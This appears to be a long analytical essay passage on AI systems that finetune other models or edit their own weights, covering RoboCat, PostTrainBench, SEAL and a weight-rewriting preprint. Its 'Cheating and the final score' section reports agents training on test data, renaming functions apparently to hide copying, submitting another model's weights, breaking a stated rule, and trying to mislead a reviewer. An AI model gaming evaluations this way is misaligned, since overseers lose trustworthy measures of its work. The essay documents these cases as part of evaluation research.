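Many practice attempts fail, but they can still be useful. If the arm drops the apple beside the bowl, the episode still shows how to get an apple to that spot, so the software can label the episode with its last image as the goal. For successful attempts, the team also used goal pictures from other successes at the same task. The software therefore had to identify which attempts had succeeded, so people watched recorded episodes and marked the moment when the task was done, and the team trained a classifier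 on those marks.

Somebody also has to put the objects back between attempts. The team automated much of this with a "policy pool", a set of policies whose tasks undo one another. For example, after one policy had pushed a gear onto its peg, another could take it off. In some of these pools, the classifiers checked the state of the table and the software picked a suitable policy to run next. RoboCat's practice therefore relied on a library of policies with a selector, much like the drive in the practitioner's comparison.

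DeepMind's headline success rates for RoboCat, 36% for the initial version and 74% for the final one, are for tasks that were new to both. Engineers had finetuned both versions on 500 demonstrations of each task, so the figures show that the final version was better at learning from demonstrations. It had also trained on a much wider range of tasks, including new human demonstrations, so practice probably accounts for only part of the gain.

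A smaller experiment isolates the effect of practice. The team trained two networks on the same demonstrations of four tasks (lifting an apple, lifting a banana, lifting a peach, and stacking a blue object on a green one) and also trained one of them on the practice episodes. That network did better on all four tasks.

Human demonstrations can have a much larger effect. Before finetuning, one version of RoboCat, trained on a limited set of tasks, succeeded in 0% of attempts to stack a blue object on a green one with the real arm. This rose to 82% with 100 demonstrations and 88% with 500. Gato had reached 60% with the same demonstrations, although it had not trained on those objects. The final generalist succeeded in only 45% of attempts, even though its training data included practice at this task. Merging a skill back into the generalist may therefore weaken the skill.

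The final RoboCat's results on new tasks, after finetuning but without practice, varied widely:

| New task on a real arm | Success with 500 demonstrations (%) | Success with 1,000 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a bowl | 84 | 84 |
| Take fruit out of a bowl | 64 | 72 |
| Fit wooden shapes into matching holes | 6 | 13 |
| Take the shapes out again | 70 | 82 |
| Lift a gear with an unfamiliar three-fingered hand | 56 | 86 |

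RoboCat's training falls short of self-finetuning, although the paper's title calls it "self-improving". People chose the tasks, demonstrated them and set up every training run. They also started and stopped the practice sessions, and the weights stayed fixed during practice. The team acknowledge that the process was not autonomous. RoboCat's behaviour influenced what went into the next training set, but the network didn't decide what to practise or when to train.

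### What newer robot models need

Some newer robot models can learn something useful from much less data than RoboCat. Xu and colleagues finetuned $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5 on a single demonstration of each new task, compared with RoboCat's minimum of 100. But both models failed more than half the time, and the tests don't show how many demonstrations either would need to become reliable.

Finetuning also isn't always necessary. $\pi_{0.5}$ managed some tasks without any demonstration, and the robot in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* improved with its weights fixed. These newer robots may need less from people, but they don't make more of the decisions. In all these tests, people still picked the task and supplied any recordings the robot used.

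### Agents that finetune other models

Language-model agents have taken over more of the work. A base model merely continues text, and further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training on their own. Each agent got a small base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours with one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, but no training data or starter code. The rules also forbid human interaction, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the benchmark's results. The test used four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 combinations.

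In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding ability of Gemma-3-4B, a base model from Google. The agent measured the starting score, which was zero on a small sample, searched the web for coding exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test. Its first training run used about 200,000 examples and timed out after almost six hours. Without being told to, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It also fixed a loading failure caused by a missing file. The model then scored 28.7%, and a last run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus 4.5 fees.

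The best agent in these tests, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own finetuned versions averaged 51.1%.

| Version of the four models | Average (%) | Function calling (%) | School maths (%) | Competition maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.7 |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 5.1 |
| Finetuned by Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 5.0 |
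| Finetuned by their developers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 29.2 |

Putting worked examples in the prompt raised the base models to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6 could evidently run a finetuning job, but its finetuning did much better than prompting only on function calling, where a model has to write a correctly formed request to a piece of software. On the other six benchmarks, prompting did roughly as well or better. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach around 30% just by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly.

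Agents did beat the developers in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's finetuned version. But the agent was training for that one benchmark, while Google was building a general assistant. The harness mattered here too, since the same agent averaged 19.7% overall in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in an open-source one.

Newer agents are considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average from 4.5% to 36.5%, and the developer's version scored 44.8%. Sol therefore closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. Opus 4.6 had closed 36%, but the comparison is rough because that figure covers all four models. Sol's version scored higher than the developer's on function calling (93.5% to 84.0%) and far lower on creative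 writing (13.6% to 49.2%), so most of the remaining gap is in the broader skills people want from an assistant.

Researchers are now trying to train this ability directly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a source of practice tasks in which agents post-train models. The researchers collect records of this work and use them to train a model to do post-training. Several other projects improve the harness instead. One, AutoTrainess, gives the agent explicit workflows for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation, so people have decided part of the procedure in advance.

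### Finetuning models to behave better

Researchers have also used agents to finetune models for safety. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures with minimal human intervention. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers picked ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, they gave a small open model that exhibited it to five agents running Claude Opus 4.8.

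The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, wrote it up, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the possible improvement the model had achieved:

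$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark did not improve.

People chose the failures, benchmarks, target models and budget. They also banned the agents from training on test data, copying the behaviour of a stronger model, or using a larger model to generate data. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code against these rules before each run. Within these limits, the agents chose the method and data. About 74% of their methods drew on the target model's own outputs, so the small models often supplied material for their own training, but the agents decided how to use it.

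For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more informative test of whether people need to direct the work compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

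The fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check used too few questions for drops of that size to be significant.

### Cheating and the final score

An agent told to raise a model's score can sometimes do so without improving the model. In PostTrainBench, a language model audited the code and flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of a science test, repeated ten times. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, apparently to hide the copying. Kimi K2.5 broke the rules in a different way, by submitting the developer's own finetuned model after several failed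 attempts at finetuning. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid interface to generate training data, then did so hours later, when the rule had probably dropped out of its context window.

Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents cheat more, because Opus 4.6 had the best average and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But the evidence is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best average and no flags.

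Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions the model it was training had got wrong, then wrote training data aimed at those mistakes. Doing the same with customers' complaints would be ordinary debugging, but this counted as cheating because the mistakes came from the test.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as the best method for a failure. Agents can test their own work as they go, but the final score needs a check that they don't control.

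### Training another model and training oneself

The agents in these experiments trained other models. The practitioner's standard was that a general intelligence would know how to finetune *itself*, which requires access to its own weights as well as the skill.

An agent's access to its own weights depends on permission, and commercial models usually don't have that access, however good they are at finetuning. When a developer runs Opus 4.6 in a coding harness, the harness exchanges text with a company's servers, and the weights stay on those servers. The agent can download a small open model and train it, but it normally has no copy of its own weights to train and no way to replace the ones in use.

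Some companies publish their models' weights, which removes that barrier. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the best agent with published weights, GLM-5, averaged only 13.9%, less than the base models scored with examples in the prompt. The gap between open and closed models has since narrowed. On Qwen3-4B, *TrainExplorer* lists 30.3% for Kimi K3, whose weights are public, and 30.8% for Opus 4.8. An agent running Kimi K3 could in principle download its own weights and start training. But Kimi K3 is far larger than the models trained in these tests, so training it would take much more than one GPU, and somebody would have to provide the hardware.

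Chen and colleagues came closer to self-training when they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not choose the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as nearly matching its production models. That is reasonable for the audit score, but Sonnet 5 had spent the 60 hours improving performance on that audit, and the researchers didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

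Even here, Sonnet 5's own weights didn't change. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that frontier models now contribute to the development of their successors, but a successor is a different network. In RoboCat, too, each cycle ended with engineers training a new generalist. Only experimental systems such as SEAL have a model write the training data for changes to its own weights.

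### Which decisions have moved

| Decision | RoboCat | PostTrainBench | Chen and colleagues' main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a failure | People | People | People |
| Choose the goal | People | People | People |
| Obtain data | People demonstrate, RoboCat practises | Agent | Agent, under bans |
| Set up training | People | Agent, within ten hours on one GPU | Agent, within about 30 minutes a run |
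| Judge the result | Classifiers sort practice episodes, people count final successes | Agent tests drafts, outside tests and an auditor decide | Outside tests and monitors |
| Deploy it | People | Not tested | Not tested |

Language-model agents have taken over collecting data and setting up training, at least for small models and short runs. They also detect failures, such as a run that won't finish in time or a model that won't load. But a person had already decided that the model needed improving and what to improve. None of these agents decided whether the model it had trained should replace one in use.

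This doesn't show that agents would be bad at choosing goals. Rank and colleagues had to give every agent the same goals to compare scores, so their benchmark can't measure that ability. Chen and colleagues point to a more practical limit. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, their agents have no score to improve, so a person has to notice the failure and devise a way to measure it.

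## Models that write their own weight updates

The agents in PostTrainBench and in Anthropic's safety study finetuned other models, not themselves. Two experiments come closer to what the practitioner demanded of a general intelligence. In SEAL, a language model writes the material for its own next round of training. In a preprint from November 2026, a model edits its own weight matrices directly, without training. Both methods produced gains, but narrower ones than the papers' titles suggest.

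### Training data that a model writes for itself

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a language model a short passage and had it write the text on which it would then train. They call this text a self-edit. Suppose the passage states that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work. When asked to list implications, the model might write that work began in 1924 and that nobody could drive across the bridge in 1930. Software splits the list into lines and finetunes the model on them:

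$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE})$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\mathrm{SE}$ is the self-edit, $\mathrm{SFT}$ is supervised finetuning (training to reproduce a text) and $\theta'$ is the new weights. The updated model then answers questions such as "When did work on the bridge begin?" without seeing the passage.

Finetuning the model on the bare text of a passage raised its accuracy on questions about the passage only slightly, from 32.7% to 33.5%. The model probably learns a fact better when the training text states it in several ways.

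This finetuning run is the inner of two loops. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model which restatements make good training data, so SEAL adds an outer loop of reinforcement learning. The model writes several self-edits for each passage, software tries each one in a separate finetuning run, and the questions supply the reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the updated model does better on the questions} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

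The reward for a self-edit depends on the weights that receive it. A list that helped the model in one round may not help it after the next update, so Zweiger and colleagues generated new self-edits in every round. They tried two standard reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, but found the training unstable. They then used a simpler method in which they kept the self-edits that worked, discarded the rest, and finetuned the model to write more like the ones they kept.

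This filtered imitation is still a form of reinforcement learning. With $N$ passages $C_i$ and $M$ self-edits for each, the gradient that training follows is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\mathrm{SE}_{ij} \mid C_i)$$

Every self-edit with a reward of 0 drops out of the sum. What remains is behaviour cloning, except that the model imitates its own successes instead of an expert's. (The approximation lies in treating each reward as a fixed number, although it really depends on $\theta$.)

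For the passages, the selection was stricter than the formula requires. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, software scored each self-edit in three finetuning runs, and only the best one per passage joined the training set. The team did this twice. The temporary weights $\theta'$ served only for scoring, so the outer loop mainly improved how the model wrote self-edits.

### How much the reinforcement learning added

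The team tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on 974 questions about 200 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. In one version of the test, the model trained on a single passage and answered questions about it. In the other, it trained on material from all 200 passages at once.

| Training material | One passage at a time (% correct) | 200 passages together (% correct) |
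|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Summaries of SEAL usually report a rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Letting the model write implications accounted for 6.2 of those 13.5 points, and reinforcement learning accounted for the other 7.3. In the test with 200 passages together, reinforcement learning added only 2.8 points. SEAL's lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 in the single-passage test was about seven questions out of 974, so it is safer to call it a tie. The lead was wider with 200 passages, but in that test the small model's implications had beaten GPT-4.1's before any reinforcement learning.

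The wording of the instruction, which people wrote, mattered at least as much. An appendix repeats the single-passage test with five instructions:

| What the model had to write | Before reinforcement learning (% correct) | After two rounds (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
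| The passage in a few different wordings | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Asking the model for rewordings instead of implications raised its score by 9.7 points without any reinforcement learning, more than two rounds of reinforcement learning gained with the original instruction. Adding reinforcement learning to the rewording instruction raised the score further, to the best of all. Zweiger and colleagues say reinforcement learning added roughly 6 to 11 points for every instruction, but it added only 2.5 with the long list.

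### Eight puzzles chosen to be solvable

In the passage test, people set the learning rate and other training details. A second test let the model set some of them. It used the original ARC benchmark, a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3 that consists of puzzles rather than games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

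Here SEAL builds on test-time training, which briefly finetunes a model on data from the task at hand. Three pairs of grids are too few to train on, so software makes more by rotating, flipping or resizing them. The model finetunes on the enlarged set and then attempts the new grid.

The self-edit in this test is a short list of settings. The model turns each of four kinds of extra example on or off, chooses whether training counts errors on all tokens or only on those of the output grid, and sets a learning rate and a number of passes over the data. Apart from those two numbers, the settings have $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations.

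The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion weights and no special training on ARC. It filled in the form 15 times for each of 11 training puzzles, and the team reinforced the forms that led to a correct solution, except any that needed more than 375 training steps. The model then filled in the form five times for each of eight other puzzles. Of those 40 forms, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct solution. Without the reinforcement learning, the rate was 20%. When given the example grids in a prompt, with no finetuning, the model solved none of the puzzles.

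These percentages barely measure skill at ARC. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right training settings, and a single configuration designed by people solved all eight. The model could do well by choosing nearly the same settings every time. The team more or less grant this when they explain that 11 training puzzles were enough because learning one fixed self-edit doesn't take many. The test does show that a very small model can learn to choose workable settings from a menu. It can't show whether the model can tell when one puzzle needs different training from another, because the same settings work for all eight.

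### Forgetting, cost and what people supplied

In the single-passage and puzzle tests, every self-edit was applied to the same starting weights. A system that keeps learning has to accumulate updates, so the team also trained the model on eight passages in sequence, retesting it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that damage earlier knowledge.

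Computing the reward also takes a lot of compute. Methods that learn from human preferences can usually score an output by running a model over it once. SEAL has to finetune a model and then test it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds for each self-edit. One round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three runs per self-edit requires 750 finetuning runs, or about six hours on two H100 chips.

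SEAL counts as self-finetuning because the model wrote the training text for the passages and chose how to train on the puzzles. People decided nearly everything else. They selected the passages and puzzles, wrote the instruction, built the tools available to the model, defined the reward and, for the passages, searched for good training settings. A script started every update, whether or not the model needed one.

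The questions would be the hardest of these to do without. Every passage came with questions and reference answers, which ordinary documents lack. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model write its own questions while it still has the passage in view. The outer loop would then no longer depend on human question-writers, but the model might learn to write easy questions.

### Editing the matrices directly

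SEAL's self-edits are applied through ordinary training, which calculates a gradient (the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error) and uses an optimiser to make the changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had the model write the new values itself, without a gradient or an optimiser. Their preprint, dated 16 November 2026, has not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication ten days after it appeared.

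The main experiments use Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. At the start of a session, the model receives its graded answers to 256 practice math problems. On each turn, it can run Python code that reads or replaces its weight matrices, or use one of 20 "forward passes". It can use a forward pass to answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both. It can also use one to get its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

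The Python environment blocks any code that computes gradients, runs an optimiser, loads a model or accesses the network. It also blocks a few shortcuts, such as multiplying a whole matrix by one number, which would have much the same effect as changing how randomly the model picks its words.

The model that does the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout the session. It edits a copy of itself, which runs only when the model requests a test, so the edited copy never makes any of the edits.

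One of the tools weakens a direction in the hidden states. If $W$ is a matrix through which a layer writes its results, and $u$ is a direction of length 1, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\mathsf T} W$$

The product $uu^{\mathsf T}W$ gives the part of the output that points along $u$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that part to remove. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, $u$ was $(1, 0)$, and the original matrix's output was $(3, 4)$. The edited matrix would output $(2.85, 4)$ with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $(0, 4)$ with $\alpha = 1$.

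To find a useful $u$, the model in one session took 20 of its answers that had finished and 20 that had run out of tokens, averaged each group's hidden states at layer 8, and used the difference between the averages. It then removed 5% of that direction from layer 8's two output matrices.

The model judges an edit with a paired test. Both versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. If $g^0_{ij}$ and $g^1_{ij}$ are the grades (1 for right, 0 for wrong) of answer $j$ to problem $i$ without and with the edit, then the estimated effect over $m$ problems with $n$ answers each is

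$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^1_{ij} - g^0_{ij}\right)$$

A problem that goes from four to six right answers out of eight contributes 0.25. Pairing removes much of the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others, but not all of it, because even the unedited model can give different answers when run twice with the same seed.

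### Eight sessions and three edits

The layer-8 edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem. This small gain narrowly passed the significance test the team had fixed in advance ($p = 0.038$). In later sessions, the framework around the model tested a finished edit on reserved practice problems, and the model then chose to submit or withdraw it. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions of this kind.

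The model withdrew in five. Three times it had found no edit worth keeping, and twice it gave up an edit after seeing the result on the reserved problems. It submitted three:

| Session | What the model changed | Gain on reserved problems (points) | Gain on 490 held-out problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bias up by 3.0 in seven layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Five times one direction subtracted in layer 63 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
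| 8 | The same kind of bias up by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The gain in session 1 was not significant, but the other two were, by a wide margin. Subtracting a direction five times over, as in session 2, reverses the component along it and makes it four times as large, so $(3, 4)$ in the two-number example would become $(-12, 4)$. In session 8, the model changed a setting that affects how quickly a layer's running summary of the text fades. According to the model, faster fading keeps its long reasoning from getting stuck.

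Two earlier sessions, which used a slightly different version of this procedure, ended without a submission. So the model produced a clearly useful edit in two of these ten sessions.

Fan and colleagues write that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions. This is true of the sequence they report, but it wrongly suggests that the sessions built on one another. Each session started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed. Each new edit replaced the previous one without a test of whether it was better. Three unrelated edits of different quality would come out in ascending order by chance one time in six.

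It is therefore not yet known whether a second edit would add anything to the first. Fan and colleagues list further rounds on an edited model as future work. They begin their paper with Alan Turing's 1947 remark that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning. Turing continued, "but this of course does not get us very far", as The Rio Times points out.

### Answers that reach the end

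The model's main weakness was running out of tokens before it finished an answer, rather than bad mathematics. Each answer was limited to 16,384 tokens, and unfinished answers scored zero. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers to the held-out problems. This fell to 28.8% after the edit from session 2 and to 26.1% after the edit from session 8.

Since unfinished answers score nothing, dividing the overall accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives the accuracy of the finished ones:

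| Version | Finished (%) | Correct overall (%) | Correct among finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 57.2 | 86.1 |
| Session 2 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 86.1 |
| Session 8 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 86.3 |

The accuracy of finished answers, shown in the last column, hardly changes. If it had stayed at exactly 86.1%, the larger number of finished answers would have produced about 6.5 of the 6.6 points gained in session 8 and all of the gain in session 2. Most of the gain evidently comes from more answers finishing. This calculation may slightly understate the effect of the edits, because the additional finished answers probably belong to harder problems than average, and getting 86% of a harder set right would be a small improvement in itself.

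Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an answer in which the original model repeats one sentence 549 times. Such loops account for only about one in six of the answers that hit the limit. In the rest, the model was still making progress, or at least not repeating itself, when it was cut off.

The original model might reach a similar score with more tokens. In that case, the edit would look less like an advance in ability, but it would still have a practical advantage, because it takes only one session of a few hours on a single GPU, whereas extra tokens require more compute for every answer.

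It is also unclear how much the reasoning behind the edits helps. During a session the model tries several changes and keeps those that do best on its tests, and this kind of selection can improve results a lot without any understanding. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that repeatedly adds random noise to a model's weights, keeps the versions that do best on a task, and distils them into one model, all without diagnosing anything. With a seven-billion-weight model, the method reached 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and beat PPO and GRPO for the same amount of computation. With only 20 forward passes, random search would have had far fewer chances in Fan and colleagues' sessions, so the model's diagnosis probably helped. Comparing its edits with random edits chosen using the same number of tests would show how much.

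### Repairing a damaged copy

Another experiment gives better evidence of real diagnosis, because the researchers knew the right answer. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread. The copy could no longer solve anything. The undamaged model then got a session on this copy. It learned that some values were corrupt, but not which ones, where or how.

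The model first guessed that the fault lay in the earliest layers, but its tests showed otherwise. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in each of the matrices through which the layers write. In the damaged matrix the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, while the ratio in the other matrices it checked was at most 162. The model named layer 30 as the location of the fault and wrote a rule that reduced every weight larger than 15 times the median. It also wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread, so it applied the same rule to 19 healthy matrices.

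On 200 held-out problems, the copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. With only the change to layer 30, the copy reached 55.0%. With only the other 19 changes, it solved one problem. So the model had correctly identified the damaged matrix, but its mistaken changes to the other 19 lowered the copy's accuracy by 22 percentage points.

The repair also carried over to image tasks, though the model had not used images in the session. On six image benchmarks, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the original 84.3%.

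The repair did not restore what the noise had destroyed. The eight repaired rows have no measurable resemblance to the original ones and are still about ten times as large, but they are no longer large enough to drown out everything else. The fault was also unusually easy to spot. Noise at 20 and 60 times the normal spread hardly changed the model's accuracy, so the team needed a very large disturbance to have anything to repair, and a disturbance that large stands out in a simple statistic.

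Even so, the smaller models missed the damage. The nine-billion-weight model added noise to many matrices and printed the spread of each one as it did so. The damaged matrix had a spread of 0.0985 and no other exceeded 0.0124, but the model didn't comment on this and went on changing other things.

"Repairs itself" overstates what this experiment showed, because a healthy model repaired a damaged copy, and the damage could not affect the healthy model's thinking. The damaged copy could not have found the fault itself, because it produced only repetitive loops and broken text.

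### What the smaller models did

Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to three smaller versions of the model, with two, four and nine billion weights. All three started with the same weakness of running out of tokens before finishing many of their answers.

The 2B model never made an edit. Nine out of ten of its code runs failed, and it once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model ran 17 paired tests. In every test, the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding changes until it had altered 240 weight tensors, and it withdrew them all at the end.

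The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, and submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 47.5% to zero. None of the three models repaired its damaged copy.

The researchers conclude from this that the ability "emerges with scale". The 4B and 9B models didn't come close to succeeding, and their failures look like failures of method, since they could run experiments but didn't act sensibly on the results. But the comparison is uneven, because each smaller model had one complete session on its own weights, while the 27B model had twelve, most of them with the additional check. The 27B model also withdrew its edit in the one session where it had the same token limit as the smaller models.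 Since even the 27B model usually fails to find a useful edit, a single session is weak evidence about what a 9B model can do. The repair task is the fairer comparison because each size had one session, and only the largest model succeeded at it.

### Removing a fault or adding a skill

Two weeks before the preprint, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post about using one model to edit another's weights. According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights. In 93% of its answers to a mathematics test, the small model repeated itself until it hit its limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that two layers were writing into the hidden states, and weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the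 total. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%, and the test score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The same researchers then tried Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that rarely gets stuck in loops. This time Astra raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. According to the Russian-language report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), the team's explanation is that ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra don't come from one local problem that a small edit could remove.

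This comparison is the best available guide to what the 27B model achieved. Something was evidently stopping Qwen3.5-0.8B from using much of the mathematics it could already do. Gemma lacked the ability, and a far stronger editor failed to supply it. The 27B model's edits resemble the Qwen case. The accuracy of its finished answers was 86% both before and after the edits, so there is no sign that it learned any mathematics. Fan and colleagues have shown that a model can find and remove an obstacle to using a skill it already has, but not that it can write a new skill into its weights by hand.

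An edit of this kind would probably do nothing for a network that has never played game 601, unless the network could already play and something was interfering. SEAL is better suited to learning a new game, because training on new text puts new information into the weights. But in SEAL that information came from passages that people supplied, and the model put it into a form it could learn from.

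### Who checks the edit

In the earlier sessions, the 27B model alone decided whether to submit an edit, relying on tests with practice problems, including some it had used to find the edit. In the later sessions, the framework ran one test on 256 reserved problems that the model couldn't read or use before the model decided. The model sensibly withdrew the two edits that had each gained only 0.2 points.

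However, the check was a poor predictor of held-out results. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, but on the held-out problems one gained 0.5 points and the other 6.6. The edit from session 2 did far better than either on the check but came second on the held-out problems. This may be partly because the check cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the held-out test allowed four times as many. An edit that helps a model finish short answers may not help as much with long ones.

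The reserved problems, like the held-out ones, were all mathematics, so they could not have shown whether an edit had made the model worse at writing or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Fan and colleagues want every new version that a model makes of itself to be evaluated for safety as well as for the task, and confirmed by a person before anyone uses it.

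## Whether the ability to finetune itself is a threshold of generality

The practitioner held that even a weak general intelligence "would know how to finetune itself, or do the equivalent". Language models can now do parts of this, but whether that makes them more general depends on what the practitioner's sentence demands. It could mean that a general system can:

- start a training run on itself
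- tell what it lacks and choose an update that supplies it
- keep doing so without losing earlier skills.

An ability marks a threshold of generality only if every general system has it and no narrow system does.

### Starting a training run

Suppose a shop's software forecasts umbrella sales, and a script in the software retrains the forecaster every night on the day's receipts. The software retrains itself, but it will never forecast anything except umbrella sales.

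Cursor Tab, a commercial model, suggests edits to programmers as they type. It learns during use from more than 400 million requests a day, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It learns only to predict which edits programmers will accept. Engram, a start-up, goes further and describes its models as "always training", as its founders discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. The company's description of its own product isn't evidence of how general the models are.

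Starting a finetuning run isn't necessary for generality either, at least for learning tasks of moderate size. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 with its weights fixed. One could object that these games are short and that a general intelligence should also be able to learn things that take months. But that objection is about how much a system can learn, which doesn't depend on who starts the training. Giving a model access to its own weights would not by itself make it more general.

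### Choosing the right update

Knowing what to train on is much harder, and it is closer to what the practitioner's word "know" suggests. A network that keeps losing game 601 would have to work out whether it misjudges jumps or fails to recognise enemies, for example, and then find a way to practise that skill. Psychologists call this kind of self-knowledge metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for assessing general intelligence, includes knowledge of one's own limitations and of what helps or hinders learning.

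A narrow system could also finetune itself. A chess program might detect that it loses endgames and train on endgame positions until it stops losing them, but it would still play only chess.

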